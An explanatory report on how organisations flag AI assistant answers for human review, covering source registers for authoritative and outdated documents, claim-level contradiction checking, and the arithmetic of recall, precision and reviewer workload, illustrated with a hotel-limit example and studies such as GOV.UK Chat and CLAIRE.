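# Flagging AI-generated answers for human review: contradictions with authoritative sources, outdated documents and reviewer workload

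## What a flag does and why most outputs go unread

Companies and public bodies use language models to answer questions from their own documents, such as staff handbooks, policy manuals and published guidance. These systems produce far more answers than people can check. A flag marks an AI-generated output for review by a person. An output without a flag usually reaches its reader without anyone else checking it, so the choice of what to flag largely determines which errors the organisation has a chance to correct.

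Most such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches relevant documents and a language model writes its answer from them. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Bloomberg, the financial information company, that searched wikis, policy manuals, knowledge-base articles and product documentation. Over a month, 55 employees in roles such as support, operations and compliance put about 4,000 questions to it. They liked the fluent answers but repeatedly found invented links, citations to real documents that lacked the relevant text, and claims that the sources did not support.

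Reading every answer soon becomes impractical. GOV.UK Chat is an assistant that answers the public's questions from UK government guidance. Its first pilot drew 23,838 questions from 10,136 people, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The team scored 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand, under 5% of the total, along with 419 whole conversations. In a later pilot inside the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 of them. Reviewing half the answers is feasible in a small test but would be hard to sustain once everyone with the app can ask questions.

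### One answer, from question to review

Suppose an employee of a public body asks its AI assistant for the maximum she can claim for a hotel night in London. The current travel policy, which the finance department revised in April, sets the limit at £180, but an older guide on the staff wiki still lists £150.

Before anyone asks a question, someone has to choose what the assistant may search. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes using page metadata to favour authoritative, up-to-date content, splitting pages into coherent sections, and weighting document types so that more current pages rank higher. When a user asks a question, the search finds the sections closest to it in meaning. The system puts these in the model's prompt with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite them, and the model then drafts a reply.

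A check can run before or after the model drafts an answer, and Kabra and colleagues run theirs before. In a first call, the model copies passages from the retrieved documents. A simple program then counts how many of each passage's five-word sequences also occur in the document it cites. The program keeps a passage if more than 70% of them match and trims it to the matching part if fewer do. If none match, it searches the other retrieved documents for the passage, then corrects the citation or drops the passage. In a second call, the model writes the answer from the remaining text.

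The test used about 500 real questions. With the larger of two models, the share of answers that cited at least one document from the experts' list rose from 73% under plain prompting to 93%. The share that cited a document outside the retrieved set fell from 18% to zero. The extra step added about two seconds to a ten-second wait.

Checks like this one supply signals, which are measurable properties of an output or its sources that may make an error more or less likely. The age of the wiki guide is another signal. If the signals' combined score passes a threshold, the system flags the answer and queues it for review. A reviewer then compares the draft with its source and approves, corrects or withdraws it.

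### Three ways an answer goes wrong

The hotel answer can fail in three ways:

- **The model misstates a good source.** The search fetches the current policy, and the model writes £108 where the policy has £180.
- **The model faithfully repeats a bad or outdated source.** The search fetches the wiki guide, and the model copies £150 without a slip.
- **The answer has no source.** The search fetches nothing about hotels, and the model supplies a plausible £160 from its training.

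The usual safeguard compares the answer with the retrieved text. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into claims, short statements that can be checked one at a time, and labels each as entailed by the text, contradicted by it or baseless. In its worked example, the retrieved policy limits a free trial to new users and requires identity verification, so the claims that the trial covers all users and needs no verification are contradicted. The claim that the trial lasts 14 days is entailed, and the claim that it includes priority email support is baseless because the text doesn't mention it. A single contradicted or baseless claim flags the whole answer.

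Such a check catches £108 because the policy gives a different figure, but it passes £150 because the wiki guide gives the same one. The comparison doesn't test whether the guide still applies, so a more accurate comparison would still pass £150. Yu and colleagues accept this limit by design. They treat the retrieved text as the sole authority so that anyone can verify a verdict by looking at the documents. Word matching has the same limit, since an obsolete rule that the model copies exactly will match its source.

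Researchers call an answer grounded when its claims trace back to a source. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) distinguishes this from correctness, because a source can be wrong and a true claim may have no support in one. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, adds checks for regulated settings such as banking, including one that tests whether the retrieved documents were current on the date of the decision. This check doesn't use a language model, but it requires a record of which version applied when, and it returns "unknown" if it cannot determine whether a document was current.

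An outdated source is also harder to notice in an answer than on the page itself. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ordinary web search, where people open the pages and compare them, with AI search, where the model reads the pages and people mostly see the result. The employee might have spotted an old date at the top of the wiki guide, but in the assistant's reply she sees a figure and a link. Zhong and colleagues add that a recent publication date does not guarantee that a page is current, since new pages can carry rules that no longer hold.

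Evidence on how often each failure occurs is thin. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a field test of a Korean financial chatbot in which experts confirmed 224 hallucinations. The paper uses that term for answers that conflict with the retrieved documents, go beyond them or otherwise fail to respond properly. About 37% contained unsupported details or opinions, 29% answered a question that the retrieved documents could not settle, and 20% contradicted the documents or the earlier conversation. The count excludes errors from outdated reference documents, which the paper places in a broader class of errors.

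An AI-generated answer can cite sources even when none of them answers the question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial systems and found that 98% of one product's wrong answers to ordinary questions cited sources, and 100% of another's came with retrieved text. Typically, the search had found related material that did not answer the question, and the model had answered anyway.

### Unusual answers and wrong answers

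An anomaly is an item that differs markedly from the rest of the data. Anomalies can be correct, so flagging answers for being odd can flag correct ones too. *Anomaly Detection and Classification in Knowledge Graphs* (Senaratne, Christen and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for odd entries in knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between people, places and things. One graph listed Ælfric Puttoc as both the predecessor and the successor of Ethelric, an archbishop of York. This can be correct, because such sequences do occur in politics and religion. Another pair of entries listed Marla Maples as both Donald Trump's wife and his parent, and one of those has to be false. The detector marked both cases as abnormal, and telling them apart requires knowledge of the subject.

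The reverse error matters more for an assistant that works from a large, untidy collection. If the correct figure is £180 but a dozen old wiki pages give £150, a detector that favours answers matching most of the collection would flag the correct figure and miss the wrong one.

Lack of support does not prove that an answer is wrong either. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from scientific literature, a model judged whether the cited pages supported each answer. On multiple-choice questions, 15 of the 16 unsupported answers were correct, compared with 22 of the 25 supported ones. On free-form questions, support was only weakly associated with correctness: 8 of 14 supported answers were correct, compared with 5 of 12 unsupported ones. The samples are tiny, and the same model produced and judged the answers, so the results are weak evidence about other systems. They are still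 a reason to measure how well a signal predicts error before relying on it.

### Recall, false positive rate, precision and base rate

Four numbers describe how well a set of flags performs. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of wrong outputs that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong.

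Take 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate:

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detector raises 65 flags, of which 16 are right, a precision of about 25%. Most flags are false alarms even though the detector makes few mistakes on correct answers, because 5% of 980 is a larger number than 80% of 20. The flags are still useful. A reviewer who read 65 answers at random would expect to find one or two wrong ones, and here the same reading turns up 16. The general formula is:

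precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A base rate of 2% is realistic for some systems. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* counted 64 and 70 wrong answers in 3,000 for two products, excluding questions that the documents could not answer. Other counts are much higher, partly because they use stricter definitions. The Government Digital Service puts GOV.UK Chat's accuracy at 90%, up from 76% at its earliest benchmark, but it often marks an answer inaccurate for covering only part of the question. In the Korean field test, assessors marked 960 of 2,265 answers as errors of some kind. Experts inspected 434 of these and confirmed about half as hallucinations. Cho and colleagues estimated from this that 21.9% of all the answers were hallucinations. At that base rate, the detector in the table would have a precision of about 82%.

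For the same reason, a precision figure from a benchmark rarely carries over to live use. Half the items in Cho and colleagues' test set are deliberately wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 91% precision and 80% recall on it, which implies a false positive rate of nearly 8%. If 2% of answers were wrong, the same recall and false positive rate would give about 17% precision.

Differences between detectors matter as much. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers and found false positive rates from 4% to 70%. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the fabricated references but also flagged 41% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references were fabricated, 24 of every 25 it flagged would be genuine. Kim and colleagues conclude that the false positive rate determines the review effort and so limits where such tools can be used.

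*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a case close to those in the table, using 1,161 authentic peer reviews of scientific papers with 20 known hallucinations among them. A model trained for the task found all 20 at a false positive rate of 22.1%, which left 272 reviews for someone to read. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 at a rate of 0.3%, which left roughly 20 reviews to read. The difference in reading is clear, but the difference in recall is uncertain because, with only 20 hallucinations in the sample, each miss lowers recall by five percentage points.

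### Review before release, review after release and automatic blocking

Review before release holds an answer back until a person has approved it. Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice, does this for every answer. *Caddy*, a page from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports early results from a randomised trial in which 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass on unchanged. Drafting, checking and returning an answer took about four minutes in all. *Introducing Caddy* explains that the arrangement suits places where experienced staff already supervise the advisers. At four minutes each, the questions from the first GOV.UK Chat pilot would have taken nearly 1,600 hours. Reviewers would have spent less time than that, because the four minutes include drafting, but the total shows why larger services hold back only flagged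 answers, or none.

In review after release, the answer goes out first and is examined later. GOV.UK Chat has automated monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems in live use for people to review. Its answers take 10.7 seconds on average, so the user has probably read one well before a reviewer sees it. A late review can still lead to a correction, or to the removal of a bad page before the next person asks. The human review section of DSIT's official record for the app pilot instead describes checking by users, who see which pages informed the answer and are encouraged to check them. A user who opens the page can spot a misstatement in the answer, but this does little to help when the page itself is out of date.

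Automatic blocking involves no reviewer. GOV.UK Chat has one set of guardrails that blocks inappropriate questions and another that validates the model's responses. Blocking is fast and works at any volume, but it also stops correct answers, and no one checks them and releases them. Used this way, the detector in the table would withhold 49 correct answers to stop 16 wrong ones. In *PageRecall*, withdrawing the unsupported multiple-choice answers cut accuracy from 90% to 54%, because nearly all of them were right and blanks counted as wrong. A reviewer could have kept the correct ones, but checking them would have taken time and attention.

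To place flags well, an organisation first decides which of its documents prevail when they disagree, and records whether each still applies. It can then detect answers that contradict the authoritative source, which may not be the document the search returned. Next it looks for answers that rest on documents that are old, superseded or dormant, meaning that nobody has opened, cited or revised them for a long time. It also identifies the subjects where the law or the consequences of an error call for review. It then combines these signals into one score and sets a threshold based on the consequences of errors and the hours its reviewers have. Finally, it organises what reviewers do with the flags, measures what the flags miss, and adjusts them.

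## Deciding which sources prevail and recording whether they still apply

The wiki guide in the hotel example passed the check because the system had no record that the April travel policy had replaced it. A source register provides that record by listing, for each subject, the document that prevails and the start and end dates of the period in which it applies. A spreadsheet is enough if the search step can look up each document in it before the model starts writing.

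The authoritative source on a subject is the document chosen to prevail when documents disagree, though it can still contain mistakes.

### What an entry contains

Suppose the same public body rewrote its annual leave policy this spring and cut the unused leave that staff can carry into the next calendar year from ten days to five. The register would hold one entry for the new version and keep the entry for the old one:

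| Field | Current policy | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Annual Leave Policy, version 4 | Annual Leave Policy, version 3 |
| Owner | Head of HR | Head of HR |
| Rank | 2 (organisation-wide policy; legislation is 1) | 2 |
| Scope | All employees; annual leave only | All employees; annual leave only |
| Effective date | 1 April 2026 | 1 April 2023 |
| End date | None | 31 March 2026 |
| Replaced by | None | Version 4 |
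| Last confirmed | 14 September 2026 | 12 January 2026 |
| Written by | A person | A person |

A document's validity interval runs from its effective date through its end date, or indefinitely if it has no end date. The document applies on any day in that interval. The relevant day depends on the question. An employee who asks in October 2026 how much leave she could carry over at the end of 2025 needs version 3, and the correct answer is ten days.

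A rule can take effect long after it is published. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) on 2 February 2024, and the rule took effect on 2 February 2026. During those two years, an assistant that gave priority to the newest document would have described requirements that did not yet apply.

"Last confirmed" is the date the owner last checked that the document still applies. It distinguishes an old policy that HR still endorses from one that HR has forgotten. The date of the last edit can't show this, because correcting a typo changes it. The owner should be a job role, because a named person may leave.

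The "Replaced by" field lets a program follow the chain from any old version to the current one. If version 4 had replaced only the carry-over rules, the register would need separate entries for the chapters to avoid wrongly retiring the rest of version 3.

### Ranking sources that disagree

A ranking can draw on legal force, issuing body, specificity and recency. The order in which an organisation applies them matters, and this one suits most internal collections:

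1. Set aside documents that did not apply on the relevant day or whose scope excludes the case.
2. Prefer greater legal force. Legislation prevails over the organisation's policy, and policy prevails over guidance that explains it.
3. Between documents of equal force, prefer the one from the body responsible for the subject. On hotel limits, the finance department's policy prevails over HR's staff handbook.
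4. If the same body issued both, prefer the more specific.
5. If they are equally specific, prefer the later one.

Recency is the last criterion for deciding which source prevails because unofficial pages are often newer than the policies they describe. For example, a team leader's wiki page from last week should not override a policy from last year.

The recency and specificity rules can conflict. In 2021 HR issued a rule letting night staff at the contact centre carry over eight days of leave, because the centre can't spare them in December. Version 4 of the general policy, which is newer, limits "all employees" to five days and does not mention the 2021 rule. The limit for night staff is therefore five days if the newer document prevails, or eight if the more specific one does.

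Under the order above, the answer is eight. People who write a general policy often don't have every exception in mind, so their silence about an exception is weak evidence that they meant to end it. Lawyers use a similar presumption when statutes conflict. But HR may have written "all employees" precisely to end the exceptions, and the two texts don't show what it intended. The answer is therefore provisional until HR decides. If the exception has ended, the 2021 rule gets an end date, and if it continues, version 4 gets an exclusion for night staff in its scope. Either change removes the clash from the register.

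Some sources that appear to conflict don't need to be ranked. For example, if the law sets a minimum amount of leave and an employer's policy grants more, the employer can comply with both.

### Flagging the sources as well as the answer

When the ranking doesn't resolve a conflict between two authoritative sources, flagging only the answer wastes reviewers' time. If 40 questions a month concern carried-over leave, reviewers will face the same conflict 40 times, and some may decide on five days and others on eight. Flagging the two documents as well lets reviewers resolve the conflict once.

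When two documents conflict, the system should open a single case that quotes both passages and send it to the owners of both documents. If they can't agree, someone senior should decide. Until the conflict is settled, the system can hold back answers that rely on either document, or give both figures and say that the organisation is resolving the difference. Once it is settled, the owners update the register and trace earlier answers that relied on the rejected document. They can trace those answers only if the system has logged which version of which document each answer used.

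### How regulated industries control obsolete documents

Manufacturers faced a version of this problem long before language models, because a worker who follows an obsolete instruction can make a faulty product. They address it with document control, a set of procedures for approving, distributing and withdrawing documents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers document control in ISO 9001, which applies to quality management in any industry, and ISO 13485, which applies to medical devices.

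ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026 (Brunato, *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September 16, 2026*). Organisations certified to the 2015 edition have until 30 September 2029 to move to the new one, according to Uncountable's *ISO 9001:2026 is here. Is your quality evidence ready?* Both editions will therefore be in use for three years, and a register needs to record which one each site follows.

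Clause 7.5.3 of ISO 9001:2015, reproduced in a handout from ASA, an association of aviation suppliers, requires organisations to address distribution and use, storage and preservation, control of changes, and retention and disposition. None of these four items mentions obsolete documents by name. *ISO 9001:2026*, LRQA's guide to the draft of the 2026 edition, reports that "available as documented information" replaced "maintain documented information". A draft can change before publication, so a register entry should point to the published standard. Uncountable likewise advises companies to work from the published text.

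ISO 13485 is more explicit. Grand Avenue, which sells document-control software, quotes clause 4.2.4(h) of the 2016 edition as requiring companies to "prevent the unintended use of obsolete documents and apply suitable identification to them." To do this, the company's software shows only documents marked "Effective" in a default search. Users have to change the settings to see older revisions, which carry a red warning.

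The same requirement now applies to manufacturers under US law. The FDA's earlier rule required them to remove obsolete documents promptly from every point of use, according to MedDeviceGuide. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) confirms that the replacement rule took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485:2016 by reference. Under eCFR's *§ 820.10 Requirements for a quality management system*, a manufacturer must document a system that meets the standard's applicable requirements. A device made in breach of the section counts as adulterated, and its manufacturer may face regulatory action.

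eCFR's *§ 820.7 Incorporation by reference* works like a small source register. It lists the standard's title, edition and date (third edition, 1 March 2016), along with the sections of the regulation that rely on it. Because the reference is to a dated edition, a fourth edition from ISO would not change the US requirement until the FDA amended its rule. The standard itself builds on ISO 9001:2008, and ISO (2016) notes in the introduction that a later edition had already superseded that one. A program that treated every document with an obsolete ancestor as obsolete would therefore reject a standard that US law currently requires.

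The eCFR also shows why rank and currency need separate fields. It is the continuously updated online version of US federal regulations, but each page carries a notice that it is not an official legal edition.

An organisation can withdraw a document from use and still keep it. FDA's *MDSAP QMS Document Control*, a procedure for an international audit programme, requires staff to retain obsolete documents. I3CGlobal's *ISO 13485 Document Control* recommends marking them, removing them from active use and keeping at least one copy. An AI assistant can follow the same practice by searching only documents in force unless the question concerns an earlier date. If version 3 of the leave policy were deleted, the assistant could not answer the question about 2025.

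When a company withdraws a document, it also has to withdraw or correct copies of its content elsewhere. Uncountable recommends that companies trace each change to every specification, form and training record it affects. For the leave policy, that includes FAQ pages, wiki guides and saved answers that still give ten days.

### What 13 years did to a vetted collection

A collection can go out of date even if experts vetted every document in it. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. They tested an AI version of Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union, before its relaunch, as Iceland prepared for a referendum on resuming membership talks. The service's archive holds about 670 relevant articles, which experts wrote and editors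 approved between 2011 and 2013, and nobody has updated them since.

The researchers generated 287 questions from the current debate and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice, once from the archive and once from the open web. Five reviewers, whom the paper calls domain experts, assessed 449 of the answers. They were social science students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, with a background in European affairs. They scored each answer on seven criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

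Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of 187 web answers (35%) and in 16 of 262 archive answers (6%). These rates can't be used to compare the reliability of the two, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but an archive article only as outdated. Most flags also represent one person's judgement. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers each flagged a source in just six of those.

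The 6% figure probably understates how far the archive had aged. Archive answers addressed the question in only 48.5% of evaluations, compared with 91.5% for web answers. In most of the failures, the model responded that the archive lacked enough information. The researchers attribute part of this to questions about developments in 2026, which articles from 2013 could not cover. Ageing therefore appeared more often as a missing answer than as an outdated source. When archive answers did address the question, reviewers judged 87% of them publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% for the web.

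A register with "last confirmed" dates would have exposed the untouched articles, but it can't list documents that nobody has written. An organisation also needs a log of the questions its collection didn't cover, so that owners know what to add.

In a separate run, the study tested whether listing trusted sites in the prompt would keep out weak sources. The list raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%, so about four in five citations still went to other sites. An organisation that wants its register to control which sources reach the model should apply it in the search step.

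Ranking whole websites can be too coarse as well. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news portal, received eight flags, and all those for untrustworthiness were on opinion pieces by members of the public, not the newsroom's own reporting. It is therefore better to rank individual documents, or at least sections of a site.

### How an unfit source gets in

The Welsh journalist Ben Black used to publish an invented story on his community news site, Cwmbran Life, every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked the story as a prank that afternoon, according to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*. The next day he found that a larger national news site had copied it, and he could not get the copy taken down. Five years later, Google's AI Overview, the generated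 summary above its search results, stated that the town reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. A learner-driver website also carried the claim.

It isn't clear which page the AI Overview drew on, but Black's correction changed only his own page, and the copies kept the claim without his label. Someone who checked the AI Overview against the driving website would have found the same claim and might have taken that as confirmation, although both came from the same joke. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a similar case, in which Google's AI Overview presented a joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Alex Reviews Tech's *No, your computer isn't powered by tiny microscopic bees* traces the bee joke to an April Fools' post from 2021.

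Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose three authors each have a 5% chance of getting a figure wrong. If they work independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If two of them copy the first, the chance is one in 20.

AI-written text can create this false agreement inside an organisation. Suppose the assistant misreads the hotel limit as £108 and an employee pastes its answer into a travel FAQ. Another assistant then uses the FAQ to write a guide for new staff. The next search finds the policy, which gives £180, and two documents that give £108. The two documents seem to confirm each other, but both repeat the same misreading.

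It is unclear how often this happens inside organisations, but related risks have appeared elsewhere. Shao warns that AI-generated inaccuracies may contaminate the data used to train later models. Retrieval can spread an error sooner, because a new document can influence answers as soon as the search step indexes it. In the Icelandic study, the most-cited website was an aggregator that used a language model. The aggregator had also supplied the material for the test questions and the list of trusted sites, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that its selection biases could have affected their system.

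This is why the register records whether a person or an AI system wrote each document. An entry for AI-written text should also list the documents the text drew on. The text should rank below all of them and never count as separate support for a claim they contain. The entry can also record a person's approval, but approval doesn't make the text an independent source. Comparing five-word sequences, as Bloomberg's assistant did to check quotations, could find unlabelled copies but would miss thorough paraphrases.

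### When the authority is wrong

One objection to a register is that authoritative sources can contain mistakes. If HR had published version 4 with a misprint that allowed 15 days instead of five, a check against the register would flag answers that correctly said five days and pass those that said 15. A contradiction shows only that an answer and a source conflict, so reviewers need further evidence to establish which is wrong.

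How much weight an authoritative source deserves depends on what kind of document it is. The leave policy creates the rule it states, so an answer that contradicts it is wrong, unless the policy contains a misprint or conflicts with the law. A news article or an encyclopedia entry only reports facts, and may report them wrongly; even a heavily edited work such as Wikipedia contains errors. A contradiction with a high-ranking source of this kind is a reason to check the answer, and the reviewer may need to consult the original evidence.

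Reviewers therefore must be able to record that the source was wrong and send the case to its owner. If reviewers keep finding the same document wrong, its owner should correct it or lower its rank. People outside the team that maintains the register should also examine which sources it treats as authoritative. Einarsson and colleagues warn that restricting a public service to approved sources concentrates editorial power in whoever keeps the list. That matters little for a hotel limit, which the finance department has the right to set, but a great deal for a service that informs voters before a referendum.

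## Detecting contradictions with an authoritative source

The source register lets a program compare the £150 hotel answer with the April travel policy, regardless of which document the search fetched. The figure in the policy is different, so the answer fails the check.

A claim contradicts a source if the two can't both be true of the same thing, at the same time and within the same scope. To find contradictions, a program splits the answer into claims and restores any context that the splitting removed. It then searches the authoritative documents for evidence that supports or opposes each claim, labels the claim, and combines the results into one score for the answer.

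### Splitting the answer into claims

A checker that judges a long text as a whole tends to miss a single wrong detail. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports results on 558 summaries of news articles, 57 of which contained something the article did not support. A commercial model that read each summary once caught 21 of the 57. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which also checks each summary sentence by sentence, caught 33.

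Suppose a manager asks the public body's assistant about sickness absence, and it replies: "Sickness absence among office-based staff fell in 2025/26. The average was six days. Staff can be off for ten days before they need a doctor's note."

Each sentence makes one claim, but the second omits whose average it gives and for which year. The program rewrites it as "Office-based staff averaged six days of sickness absence in 2025/26." Researchers call this step decontextualisation. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) defines the goal of this step as a claim that makes sense on its own, with names specified and pronouns resolved.

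A language model can do all of this. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to extract 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. The model split each sentence, replaced pronouns and incomplete names, and restored missing times, causes and comparisons. It then added any background the claim depended on and checked that the result was verifiable. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, and the longest contained 24. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly.

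Splitting an answer into claims seems to be one of the more reliable steps. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One claim misstated the original response, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. The claims came from only 15 responses, and messier documents may well produce more errors. *TriQua* (2026) lists lost context, ambiguity, splitting too finely and changing the meaning as typical errors. For example, a program might cut "night staff can carry over eight days if their manager agrees" after "days". The claim would then lack its condition, and a checker could report a contradiction that wasn't in the original sentence.

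### Searching for evidence on both sides

The checker starts with the documents listed in the register. For sickness absence, these might include the absence policy and the annual workforce report. The checker can read a short document in full, which avoids search errors, but it needs to search a long manual or a large collection for the relevant passages.

Most search steps rank passages by how close they are in meaning to the query, and a passage that says the opposite can look just as close as one that agrees. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited documents to support the opposite of an original statement while keeping the context the same, which produced about 63,000 pairs. Dense retrievers, which compare numerical representations of meaning, stayed near chance at telling the original from the edited version. BM25, an older method based on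 shared words, did substantially better. A search that can't tell the two versions apart may still return the contradicting passage, but it can't favour it. The checker should therefore fetch several passages and leave the next step to judge whether any of them contradicts the answer.

It can also search twice, once with the claim and once with its negation. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) uses a language model to write the negations, but one of its examples shows that this can fail when the claim contains a number. Given the claim that 5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight, the model wrote a "negation" stating that 95% is not due to it, which means the same thing. A safer second query leaves the number out. "After how many days do staff need a doctor's note?" should find the rule whether the limit is seven, ten or 14 days.

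Some passages that contradict a claim share few words with it. *MRMR* (2025), a test of search systems, includes a case in which a car drives three metres behind another vehicle. The system has to find the safe-distance rule that the driver is breaking, which requires reasoning about the situation as well as matching words.

### Labelling each claim

The checker now labels each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information", much the same three labels that Yu and colleagues used. Niwa and colleagues also tie each label to a stated date, because the truth of many claims changes. For the sickness answer, the results are:

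| Claim | Authoritative source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sickness absence among office-based staff fell in 2025/26. | Workforce report: absence fell in every staff group in 2025/26. | Supported |
| Office-based staff averaged six days of sickness absence in 2025/26. | Workforce report: staff averaged eight days in 2025/26. | Not enough information |
| Staff can be off sick for ten days before they need a doctor's note. | Absence policy: staff need a doctor's note after seven days. | Refuted |

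The figures in the second row differ but can both be true, because the report's average of eight days covers all staff and the average of six covers only office-based staff. Suppose the body employs 2,000 people, of whom 1,200 are office-based. An average of eight days for everyone makes 16,000 days, and an average of six for office-based staff accounts for 7,200 of them. The other 800 people would then have taken 8,800 days, or 11 each, which is quite possible. The report therefore doesn't show whether the figure of six is right.

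If the program had not restored the context, the checker would have compared "The average was six days" with "staff averaged eight days" and wrongly reported a contradiction. It can make the same mistake when it compares figures for different years.

*Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) separates direct conflicts from differences in level of detail, changes over time and missing data. Only a direct conflict should count as a contradiction. A change over time may mean that the answer used an outdated document, which is a separate signal.

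A checking program also needs to keep "not enough information" separate from "refuted". In Niwa and colleagues' data, human annotators found 13% of claims refuted and could not settle another 29%, although nearly every claim had candidate pages to check. A program that treated both labels as contradictions would flag about three times as many claims as one that flagged only refuted claims.

### Turning claim scores into one score

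Many checkers give each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be refuted. The program can average these scores or take the highest. FActScore, the 2023 measure that pioneered the split-and-check approach, reports the share of an answer's claims that have support, which is a kind of average. An average is useful for comparing models over thousands of answers, but one serious error in a long answer may barely change it.

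The highest claim score is usually better than the average for deciding which answers a person should read. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, and the checker scores one at 0.95 and the rest at 0.02. The average is about 0.07, almost the same as for an answer in which every claim scores 0.07. The highest scores, 0.95 and 0.07, distinguish the two answers.

The drawback is that every additional claim is another chance of a false alarm. If the checker wrongly flags each correct claim with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in an answer with *n* correct claims is:

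1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each correct claim has a 2% chance of being falsely flagged and errors are independent, an answer with 20 correct claims has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, chance of getting at least one flag. The chance is about 20% for 11 claims and 55% for 40. In practice, false flags tend to cluster, since a single misread date can affect several claims in one answer. Clustering lowers the share of correct answers that get a flag, but the average is still 0.4 falsely flagged claims per 20-claim answer.

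To keep the false alarm rate for a 20-claim answer at 5%, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of correct claims, or one in 390. A threshold that strict would miss many real contradictions. A second check on the claims that look refuted is often a better way to cut false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson's product counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. If each model had a 2% false positive rate and their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only one correct claim in 2,500. But models share many of their errors, so the real gain is smaller.

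The program can also give more weight to claims that answer the question directly, since mistakes in them matter more than mistakes in supplementary claims. But checkers seem to be less accurate on direct answers. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested scored 4 to 12 percentage points lower on them than on supplementary claims, although the difference was statistically significant for only three models. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 correctly judged 67% of direct answers and 77% of supplementary claims.

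### CLAIRE and the contradictions in Wikipedia

The best evidence on how these steps work in a large collection comes from Wikipedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a Stanford University system that looks for facts in Wikipedia that other parts of Wikipedia contradict. The paper's main results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, so newer models may do better.

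The formal task starts with a collection of documents *C* and a short, self-contained fact *f* from one of them. The fact is inconsistent if *C* contains some set of documents *E* that refutes it:

inconsistent(*C*, *f*) = true if there is an *E* ⊆ *C* such that *E* refutes *f*; otherwise false

A single contradicting passage shows that a fact is inconsistent with a collection, so confirming that it is consistent requires checking the whole collection. Ordinary fact-checking often stops at the first passage that settles a claim, which assumes that no other passage contradicts it. For example, one Wikipedia article states that François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere dated the title to the year of his birth. A checker that found the article first would have stopped without seeing the table.

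CLAIRE is an agent, meaning that a language model decides what to do next after seeing each result. It can take up to ten steps per fact, and each search retrieves 15 passages. Between searches, it can request background to distinguish people or things with similar names, or an explanation of a technical term, such as the tie-break rules in tennis. At the end, it gives the fact an inconsistency score from 0 to 1 and shows its evidence to a person.

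Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them as inconsistent, which is 3.3% of the sample. The researchers call this a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. But the sample is small, and their 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, so 1.6% is a safer lower bound.

In the same sample, CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, of which 23 were confirmed contradictions, a precision of 52%. The other 21 flags were false alarms among 677 facts with no confirmed contradiction, a false positive rate of about 3%. At that rate, an answer with 20 correct claims would have a 47% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent.

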